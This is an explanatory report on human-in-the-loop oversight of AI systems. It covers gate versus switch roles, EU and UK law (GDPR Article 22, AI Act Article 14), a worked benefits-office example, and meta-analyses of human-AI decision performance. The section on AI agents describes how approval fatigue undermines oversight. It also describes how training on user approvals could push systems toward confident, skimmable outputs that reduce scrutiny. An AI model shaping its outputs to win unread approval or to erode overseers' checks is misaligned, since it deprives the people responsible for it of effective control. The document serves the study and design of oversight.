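# Human-in-the-loop oversight as a corrective add-on: which humans, whose values and whose AI

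## What does "human in the loop" mean, and what does the law require?

A human in the loop is a person who reviews, approves or can override what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces. Examples include a caseworker who checks a computer's list of suspect benefit claims and a doctor who reads a scan after software has marked it. Governments and companies often respond to worries about automated decisions by pointing to this person. In law and ethics, the related term "human oversight" refers to the requirement that someone be able to monitor an AI system effectively and intervene in it.

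Human-in-the-loop oversight has critics in law, human-computer interaction, medicine, philosophy and community research. They generally object that it takes the technical process as given and adds a person afterwards to correct it, without asking which person, whose values they apply, or whose system they work in. Whether this objection is fair depends partly on what the person is supposed to do, which is largely unclear from the phrase "human in the loop" because several fields have used it for different jobs.

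### Origins of the phrase

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller chooses a response, an actuator such as a motor or valve carries it out, and the sensor measures the result. A thermostat does this with nobody present. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest that a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues may be one of the earliest pictures of a person in such a loop. Sheridan and his colleagues distinguished operating a remote machine directly from supervising one that controls itself. In their diagram, a circuit that could run alone is connected to a person, who receives information from it and can monitor, operate or reprogram it by sending instructions back.

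Aviation researchers adopted the language as computers entered the cockpit, and much of their concern was with attention. Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on poor "out-of-the-loop" performance was mainly about operators who had lost track of what the machine was doing. In 1991, Billings had described "management by consent", which requires the pilot's involvement and so keeps the pilot at least partly aware. Wilson and colleagues draw from this literature a distinction between a control loop, in which a person gives instructions, and an information loop, in which a person only stays informed. Everyday English uses the second sense, since someone who asks a colleague to keep them in the loop does not normally expect to act.

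A variant, "on the loop", spread through research on military, aviation and vehicle systems. It describes a person who can intervene but does not have to. In the debate over autonomous weapons, Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the choice between "in" and "on" bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful.

The phrase has another meaning in machine learning. In active learning, an algorithm selects examples, a person labels them, and the algorithm trains on the labels before selecting more. This loop is meant to improve the model, and the person who labels the data has no say over any particular decision the finished model makes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) excludes such training work from its definition. It also records two further terms: "out of the loop", for systems that run without human input, and "in command", for people who decide at a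 high level what a system does.

Proposed laws differ in what they require of the human. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of bills in the United States, found that some forbid businesses to rely "solely" on AI, some make a human the "final" decision-maker, and others call for "oversight", "meaningful review" or "intervention". Depending on the bill, a worker who decides every case from the start could satisfy the law, and so could one who only handles appeals. Decision systems also lack the return path that made Sheridan's diagram a loop, which is why Wilson and colleagues think the metaphor misleads.

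### Necessary and corrective involvement

Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal one. They first specify a decision process, such as how a bank grants loans, and follow its default path, which is what happens if nobody outside the process intervenes. They then remove the person and see whether the process still produces a decision.

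A person is in the loop if no decision can be made without them. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate and call their involvement "constitutive", meaning necessary. A judge who receives a computer-generated risk score and must still rule on parole is a gate, because the score alone is not enough to release anyone.

A person is on the loop if the system always reaches a decision by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override it. The person's involvement is corrective and is compared to a switch. For example, an operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard is on the loop, because the robots go on picking items whether or not the operator is paying attention.

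If the person does nothing, a gate stops the process, while a switch lets the machine's decision stand. The two can look alike in a single case where the operator steps in, because the outcome then depends on that intervention just as it would have depended on a gatekeeper's approval.

Corrective involvement also varies in timing. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when a person monitors in real time and can change the decision at hand. It is asynchronous when a person reads the logs each day or each week, which can change only later decisions. It is anticipatory when a person sets limits in advance and revises them based on experience. One car can combine several of these forms. The driver may have to confirm each lane change (a gate) and be able to override the route (a switch), yet have no time to interrupt emergency braking. The driver can then influence the braking only by adjusting its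 thresholds beforehand.

Much of what policy calls "in the loop" is on the loop by this test. A manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, but whose silence lets it through, is on the loop. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar arrangement for online platforms. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, describes Article 20 of the act as bringing "appropriately qualified staff" into content moderation only after the initial decision, which may be automated. The broad policy sense of "human in the loop" covers both positions, so a promise to include one does not specify which position the person will hold.

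Being a gate also doesn't make someone a good check. Baum and Laux use the term human overseer only for a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An employee who must click "approve" on every file, and does so without reading it, is a necessary part of the process but doesn't oversee it. Baum and Laux even say that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

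### An example: the benefits office

To compare these positions, suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims, of which 400 are improper. An AI system flags 500 claims as suspect, and 300 of those are improper. The one reviewer assigned to check the system's outputs sees only the flagged claims.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
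| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The system finds 75% of the improper claims, and 60% of its flags are correct. The other 40% wrongly flag 200 people, about one in 48 honest claimants, who now depend on the reviewer to correct the error. The reviewer never sees the 100 improper claims that the system misses.

This reviewer is a gate for the 500 flagged claims if the office stops a payment only after the reviewer has signed. If the system suspends payment automatically and the reviewer can lift the suspension, the reviewer is a switch, and a claimant goes without money while their file is unread. The office's public description might well omit which arrangement it uses.

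The gate version also exposes a gap in Baum and Laux's definitions. Taken as one process, the office fits neither definition. The reviewer is not necessary for every decision, because unflagged claims go through with no human contribution, and the default path does not always end in a decision, because flagged claims wait for a signature. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on how one divides up the process. Here it makes sense to divide it into two, one with a gate and one with no reviewer. Only the first, which handles 5% of the claims, has a human in the loop, so the office could not accurately apply that label to the whole arrangement.

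### Data protection law in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Most of the argument is over the word "solely". Lawyers widely read it as requiring a person in the decision chain, according to Baum and Laux, who call this a gate. The word also means that an organisation with a person in the chain may fall outside the article, which some critics regard as a loophole.

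*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". A signature that has no effect on the decision should therefore not count as human involvement, though somebody still has to establish that it had no effect.

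The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and passes them to lenders, who formally decide on the loans. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a human make the final decision therefore does not automatically take the earlier, automated step outside Article 22. In the benefits office, the flag may already be the decision if the reviewer nearly always follows it. But the ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and it does not settle how the reasoning applies to a flag inside a single office.

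Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to it in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on the data protection part of the package. This agreement is only a step in the legislative process, so the present Article 22 remains in force.

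### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a more detailed standard for the systems it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system before selling it, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

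The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it;
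- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These are abilities, and Article 14 sets no figure for how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch. Baum and Laux concede that such a threshold is hard to specify when there is no clear standard for "safe enough". They still prefer Article 14 to Article 22 of the GDPR because, on their reading, compliance with Article 14 depends on whether the human was effective. They read the wording of Article 22 as concerned with whether a human was present in the chain, so a perfunctory check can satisfy it.

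Baum and Laux also argue that oversight in this sense is always corrective, but the law fits this claim less closely. Article 14 has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under this rule, no action can follow without the two verifiers, so they are gates by Baum and Laux's test. Their scheme can accommodate this because it allows one person to be both a working part of a process and its overseer, but they warn that someone in both roles may lack the critical distance that oversight needs.

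Providers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days before that date and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the act, which according to the National Law Review include AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement;
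- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a benefits office in the EU would probably have until December 2027 to comply. The amendment changed the timetable but not the wording of Article 14.

### The United Kingdom

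The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the new Article 22C has applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. People can receive information about such a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. Under UK law, human review therefore helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and is also a compliance task in its own right, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils.

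In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, considers an employer whose staff look closely at high-scoring applicants while software alone rejects everyone else. The ICO says this falls short of "meaningful" involvement, which must cover every candidate, even if specialists helped design the scoring model. The benefits office also has a person review only some cases, but there the reviewer sees the people who may lose money, and the 9,500 whom nobody reviews get paid.

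When a human makes the decision, Huq looks to older public law for a remedy. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information a decision requires. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should likewise investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable. In the benefits office, that would mean finding out that two flags in five are wrong. Huq is proposing that courts extend the duty, which is itself modest. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.

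In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a change in statute. It concluded that the law leaves developers too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks, and that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. It also said that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises the committee's standard: the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, would add that the reviewer needs the permission, practical power and time to act on that view.

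The standard would matter in benefits offices, among other places, because the committee noted that the public sector already uses AI to detect benefit fraud, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for stronger UK GDPR rules against the misuse of automated decision-making, a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator. Ministers had two months to respond, but the campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

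## Why do critics say the human is added on to a technical process?

Parliament's committee objected to reviewers who are merely present. Other critics focus on how the reviewer's job comes about. An organisation builds or buys an AI system, decides what it will do, and only then finds a person to check it. These critics argue that by then the person can correct individual results but change little else.

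No single author makes the whole argument. Assembled from several of them, it has five premises:

- Developers design the system first and fit the person to it afterwards.
- The system acts by default, unless the person stops it.
- Developers judge success by the machine's speed and accuracy.
- The person enters late and sees one case at a time.
- Nobody asks whether to use AI for the task at all.

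If these claims are all true, the person is added to a process that other people have already settled. Each claim needs separate testing because one can be true without the others. For example, a hospital might design its software carefully around its radiologists without ever asking whether it needed the software.

### The loop metaphor

Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" is inaccurate because a decision system draws information from many places, and people don't normally expect the decision to flow back to each of them. If the system in the benefits office uses tax records and application forms, stopping a payment changes neither. The phrase also obscures what matters in practice, such as what the person can see, whether the person or the machine goes first, and whether the machine waits for an instruction or carries on until someone halts it.

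They make an exception for interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback improves a model as they use it, but they consider such systems far from ready for consequential decisions. They also reject the alternative "computers in the loop", which some writers prefer because it puts people at the centre. They object that it still implies a loop and reduces the many ways of combining people and machines to a single dimension.

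This criticism works better for a single decision than for an organisation over time. If the benefits office records every flag its reviewer overturns, and the provider retrains the system on those records, information does return to the system, but weeks later. Nor does a bad metaphor prove that the oversight itself is bad, since an office could describe a sound review process poorly.

### Design around the machine

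The clearest support for the premise that design starts with the machine comes from work on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to plan and carry out tasks in many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current design puts the agent at the centre. An agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its tool use faster than anyone can properly review them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users then stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Even without this fatigue, users have conflicting roles, because they want the task finished and also have to check it.

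Mitchell and colleagues conclude that oversight is no "simple add-on" for safety, and that developers should give the overseer's needs the same importance as the agent's capability. For example, an interface could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could also rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. This second measure responds to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails.

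Mitchell and colleagues also support the premise about speed and accuracy. They say developers of agents largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. This could make oversight worse over time, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often evaluate agents partly by how users respond. If a tired overseer approves quickly and the developer counts that approval as success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next overseer will look even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues offer this as a potential effect and do not measure it. If it occurs, some AI systems do have the return path that Wilson and colleagues find missing, but that path weakens oversight.

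Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions requires users to follow a plan as it unfolds, unlike evaluating search results. They also cite users' reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is weak support for their reply, because writing an essay is different from supervising an agent and neither source shows how people fare after years of practice.

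Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but an explanation can be wrong or lead the user to settle on an opinion too early, and no interface prevents fatigue from an overlong shift. The remaining objection is that oversight will become obsolete as developers learn to align AI with human preferences. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical, so training on these preferences could weaken the scrutiny it relies on. This reply is effective against training on user approval, but less so against alignment methods that do not depend on that approval.

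Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design for oversight before they sell a system, which counts against the idea that the human is always added later. But much of what it requires is equipment. Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, critically examine its provision of interface tools for real-time control, including a stop button. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that because the act concentrates on providers, it does too little about two sources of automation bias: how a system is designed and the setting in which people use it. Even if a provider gave the benefits office an excellent screen, the office could still allow its reviewer only two minutes per file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise identifies the design of the overseer's job as something researchers have overlooked.

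Some regulators do start with the human operator. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes United States rules for systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. Designers must allow for the operator's imperfect memory and limited capacity to process information. The system must give the operator adequate warning before action is needed, explain what the automation has done, and use no more than seven colours in a display. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, regulators began to require control rooms that reflect the latest research on human operators.

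So the order of design is a choice, although an expensive one. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, acknowledge that their examples come from fields where failures kill people and expert agencies regulate heavily, and that such regulation may be less warranted elsewhere. A benefits office would be an obvious example.

### Acting by default

The claim that AI systems act unless someone stops them is too broad. Nearly all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that keeping a human in the loop is the current default. Many expected a move towards systems that act by default while people only supervise. One wanted the energy industry to start with humans in the loop and gradually release them as confidence in the system grew. Another, who worked on defence surveillance, said that national law on lethal decisions prevented such a move, but that the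 law would change quickly in an active conflict.

But a system that waits for approval comes close to acting by default if approval is routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that such an approval step "supplies no oversight at all". If the reviewer in the benefits office approves all 500 flags without reading them, the 200 honest claimants among them lose their money just as they would under automatic suspension. The premise therefore depends on how reviewers behave as well as on how engineers connected the system.

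### One case at a time

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop narrowly, as someone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They use this definition because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they call it misleading because people also choose the training data, frame the question that the system answers and act on its conclusions. They write, "It's humans all the way down." The person in the loop is only the easiest of these people for a regulator to see.

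Their example is a lift. If its task is to travel to whichever floor someone requests, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The machine is the same either way, so a legislator who requires a human in the loop must first decide where the loop begins and ends. This decision also matters for weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that a definition of autonomous weapons should focus on selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues point out that this leaves out the people who create, train and use systems that only recommend targets, although those recommendations can also lead to deaths.

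The description of human oversight as an add-on fits many laws better than it fits recent research. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes the familiar in-the-loop and on-the-loop models as only partial expressions of oversight, because they specify points where humans are involved in technical processes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose at least three levels of oversight. At the real-time level, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient. At the systemic level, a designer watches results across many patients and retrains the model if its accuracy drifts. At the compliance level, a hospital officer might use patients' reports to order retraining. Only the radiologist works case by case, but all three start from a system the hospital has already chosen.

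### Whether to use AI at all

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. By oversight, Green means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, as when a judge considers a risk score before releasing a defendant. Green argues that these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can do this effectively. Many of the policies also let an agency use an algorithm as long as somebody oversees it, so adding a reviewer can make the use permissible without anyone examining whether it is justified.

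Green argues that governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to a decision, even with a person checking it. Green does not want to ban government algorithms or abandon human oversight.

Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to flag people for fraud. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. If they didn't answer, it charged them and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' effect. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The 44% error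 rate with a reviewer suggests that this remedy left much unexamined, including whether the agency should have used such a system to find fraud.

Legislators do rule out some uses of automation in advance. France bans automated decision-making in its courts, and the EU's draft AI Act already contained a category of banned systems. Green's objection applies to the much larger number of uses that legislators permit, where the promise of a human reviewer can take the place of a reason to automate. Crootof and colleagues do not take a side on when to automate, partly because, they admit, they "generally can't agree with each other".

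### The MABA-MABA trap

They do agree on why legislators keep adding a person. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans and machines each do well in air traffic control. Machines were better at routine, repetitive work and humans at improvising. Engineers came to call this kind of division MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues say it is a trap to design systems by following such a list. A legislator notices that an algorithm cannot handle unusual circumstances, knows that people can, and adds a person. The legislator expects the strengths of both, and forgets that the combination behaves differently from either part.

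Self-driving cars show how adding a human to a technical process can go wrong. Software follows a motorway bend well but may not recognise debris on the road, so handing control to the driver seems like the solution. The driver, who has had nothing to do for an hour, then has to understand the situation and react within moments. People are good at improvising when they have been paying attention, but this driver has not been. United States regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's software had given up control less than one second before impact.

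The person and the machine can also each behave reasonably and still fail together. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, which sounds cautious. The captain did not know that this removed several safeguards and let steering pass between stations without the crew noticing. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering.

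Combining humans and machines does not have to make results worse. Crootof and colleagues note that teams of humans and computers played better chess, at least for a time, than either did alone. They object to assuming this benefit without designing for it. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, argues that regulators scrutinise algorithms closely but blindly trust the people who watch them. This looks like the opposite of the complaint made by critics of add-on oversight. Hardoon wants people and algorithms to meet the same rigorous standards. That would help, but a person and an algorithm that each pass their own test can still fail when they work together, as happened on the destroyer.

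### Nine roles for the person in the loop

People who fall into the trap also assume the human is there to make the results more accurate. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a regulator might have in mind for that human, and only one of them includes correcting mistakes.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a result to the circumstances, or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient refuses them |
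| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A dismissed employee learns why, and can decide whether to contest it |
| Dignitary | Treat the decision subject as a person and not as data | A judge passes sentence, even if software could predict reoffending better |
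| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A physician makes the final decision after software recommends a treatment |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | An organisation appoints a reviewer to tick a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in work | A driver stays in an automated truck |
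| Interface | Help people to use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

One person can hold several of these roles, but the roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons must understand how the machine reached it but may not need to be able to change it. A person whose job is to take the blame needs no power. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop play stand-in roles, but they don't estimate how many.

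The roles can also conflict. A regulator might keep a human judge for the sake of dignity and accept less accurate predictions. Friction is useful only because the person is slow, which is a defect if the aim is efficiency. Professionals who want to protect their jobs may say they are needed to correct errors, which can divert attention from the option of demanding a better algorithm. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend that legislators state which role they intend.

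This broadens the case against judging success by speed and accuracy. Suppose the reviewer in the benefits office overturns all 200 wrong flags but cannot see why the system raised them. The reviewer has performed the corrective role perfectly, yet claimants who lose their payments still receive no proper reason, and the office's error rate would not show this.

### The defence of corrective involvement

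Baum and Laux pose the most serious challenge to the critics, because they accept that an overseer stands outside the decision process but say the overseer belongs there. A person who acts as a gate is "effectively a component of the machine's operational logic". The reviewer who must clear 500 files to keep the benefits office running has a reason to keep the files moving. The overseer should be separate for the same reason that an accountant who keeps a company's books should not also audit them. Baum and Laux use "corrective" for a position in the process, whereas Crootof and colleagues use it for a purpose. A gate may be there to correct errors, while a switch may be there only to take the blame.

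Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, apply this idea to software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologists who use it belong to what they call the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy belong to a separate oversight layer. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight must be deliberate, which means an organisation has to appoint people to it, train them and give them clear responsibilities. Overseers appointed this way are added to the process from outside, but their role is planned. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, rather than by the machine's speed.

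Part of this defence is true by definition, because Baum and Laux define an overseer partly by their position outside the decision chain. It does not follow that a person in that position will oversee well. Baum and Laux concede that moving from gate to switch may make the job harder, since a person acting as a switch must stay vigilant without being engaged by taking part. Lehle and Kaesmayr argue that vigilance declines when automation is reliable, and that relying on vigilance alone for authority over a running system is "structurally insufficient".

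If Baum and Laux are right, the critics should drop the complaint that the system acts by default, because that is not a fault when a prepared person can step in. The complaint about lateness also weakens, since a weekly review of many cases can reveal errors that nobody would notice in a single case. The objections about design and measurement still hold, and Baum and Laux would probably accept them, because an overseer can't intervene effectively in a system that wasn't built for intervention. Baum and Laux do not answer Green's objection, because they deal mainly with systems in operation and do not address whether an organisation should have adopted one.

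The benefits office shows the limits of this defence. An overseer outside the daily process could check a random tenth of the 9,500 unflagged claims and expect to find about ten improper ones, which the reviewer of flagged files never sees. The overseer could also establish that 40% of flags are wrong and ask the provider to change the system. The overseer could do both without being part of the decision chain, but would need time, access and authority from the office. However, the overseer might conclude that the office should not be scoring claimants at all. The overseer could then press the stop button, but the office's managers could switch the system on again the next morning.

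## Does the added reviewer correct the machine's mistakes?

Most policies that require a human in the loop expect that person to notice and correct particular outputs that are wrong, not to question the system as a whole. Researchers have now run several hundred experiments on whether people can do this.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green compared what oversight policies require of people with what research had found people could do. The survey, finalized in 2022, began with a search for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy. Green also followed up academic papers and news stories about AI regulation, and collected manuals, policies and court cases on two controversial kinds of risk score in the United States. Judges use one to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and child welfare workers in Allegheny County use the other when deciding which families to investigate.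 The search produced 41 documents with official rules or guidance on human oversight: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about the risk scores.

Green then identified each document's central principle and sorted the documents into three groups. They were not a random sample, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
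|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the rule with a reviewer in name only |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies | People often reject good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely help |

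According to the documents in the "meaningful" group, reviewers should be able to override the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for themselves. Green doubts all three. Judges can already override risk scores, and in several parts of the United States they often did so to detain people whose scores favoured release. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine's work.

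Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the reviewer in the benefits office stops a payment although the file shows nothing improper. Police in London made this kind of error with live facial recognition when they judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

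Green also gives a reason to expect such failures. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. They have to judge predictions they could not have made as well themselves, often without seeing how the algorithm reached them. Green concludes that the "vast majority" of research counts against relying on people to do this, and that oversight policies therefore give false reassurance and, among other harms, shift blame onto reviewers.

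The evidence was less uniform than this conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County that found staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The evidence about judges is also disputable, because a judge who departs from a risk score may be weighing things the score leaves out. Green leaves open how far better design could improve oversight, a question that later research has partly answered.

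### People, machines and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input first and a person made the final decision, which is roughly the position of a reviewer who acts as a gate.

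To compare experiments that used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues calculated Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, and makes a small correction for experiments with few participants. A g of +0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation higher than whatever it was compared with.

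| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
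| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 of the 370 measurements and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant.

The last two rows matter most for a reviewer. Where the AI was stronger, the combination is compared with the AI alone, so −0.54 is the average effect of adding a person. Where people were stronger, the combination did better than either alone.

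One set of experiments kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and adding a person to the AI lowered its accuracy by four percentage points, to 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and adding a person to the AI raised its accuracy by 17 points, to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits Green's argument. If agencies adopt AI mainly where it beats their staff, they add reviewers where reviewers are least likely to help.

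These averages are a poor guide to any particular office. Almost all the variation between results (97.7%) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the tasks that researchers choose to study may not resemble ordinary work. The experiments also scored performance on measures such as accuracy, whereas a regulator may want a person there to give reasons or to treat the claimant with respect. Only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues think designers should try this more often, and they do not conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea.

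Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53). In the much smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Both patterns are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work or offered explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have introduced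 errors.

### When a reliable system starts to fail

An average over many tasks does not show what happens when a system that used to work well breaks down, which is when a reviewer should matter most. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

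Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by following the system every time. In the other three blocks, they did better than the system, so they were correcting some of its mistakes. But they did worse than people who had not yet seen its advice.

The last block measures correction directly. The system was wrong about every recording and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by rejecting its advice. Their 58% accuracy therefore means they overrode 58% of its mistakes, when guessing at random would have overridden about half.

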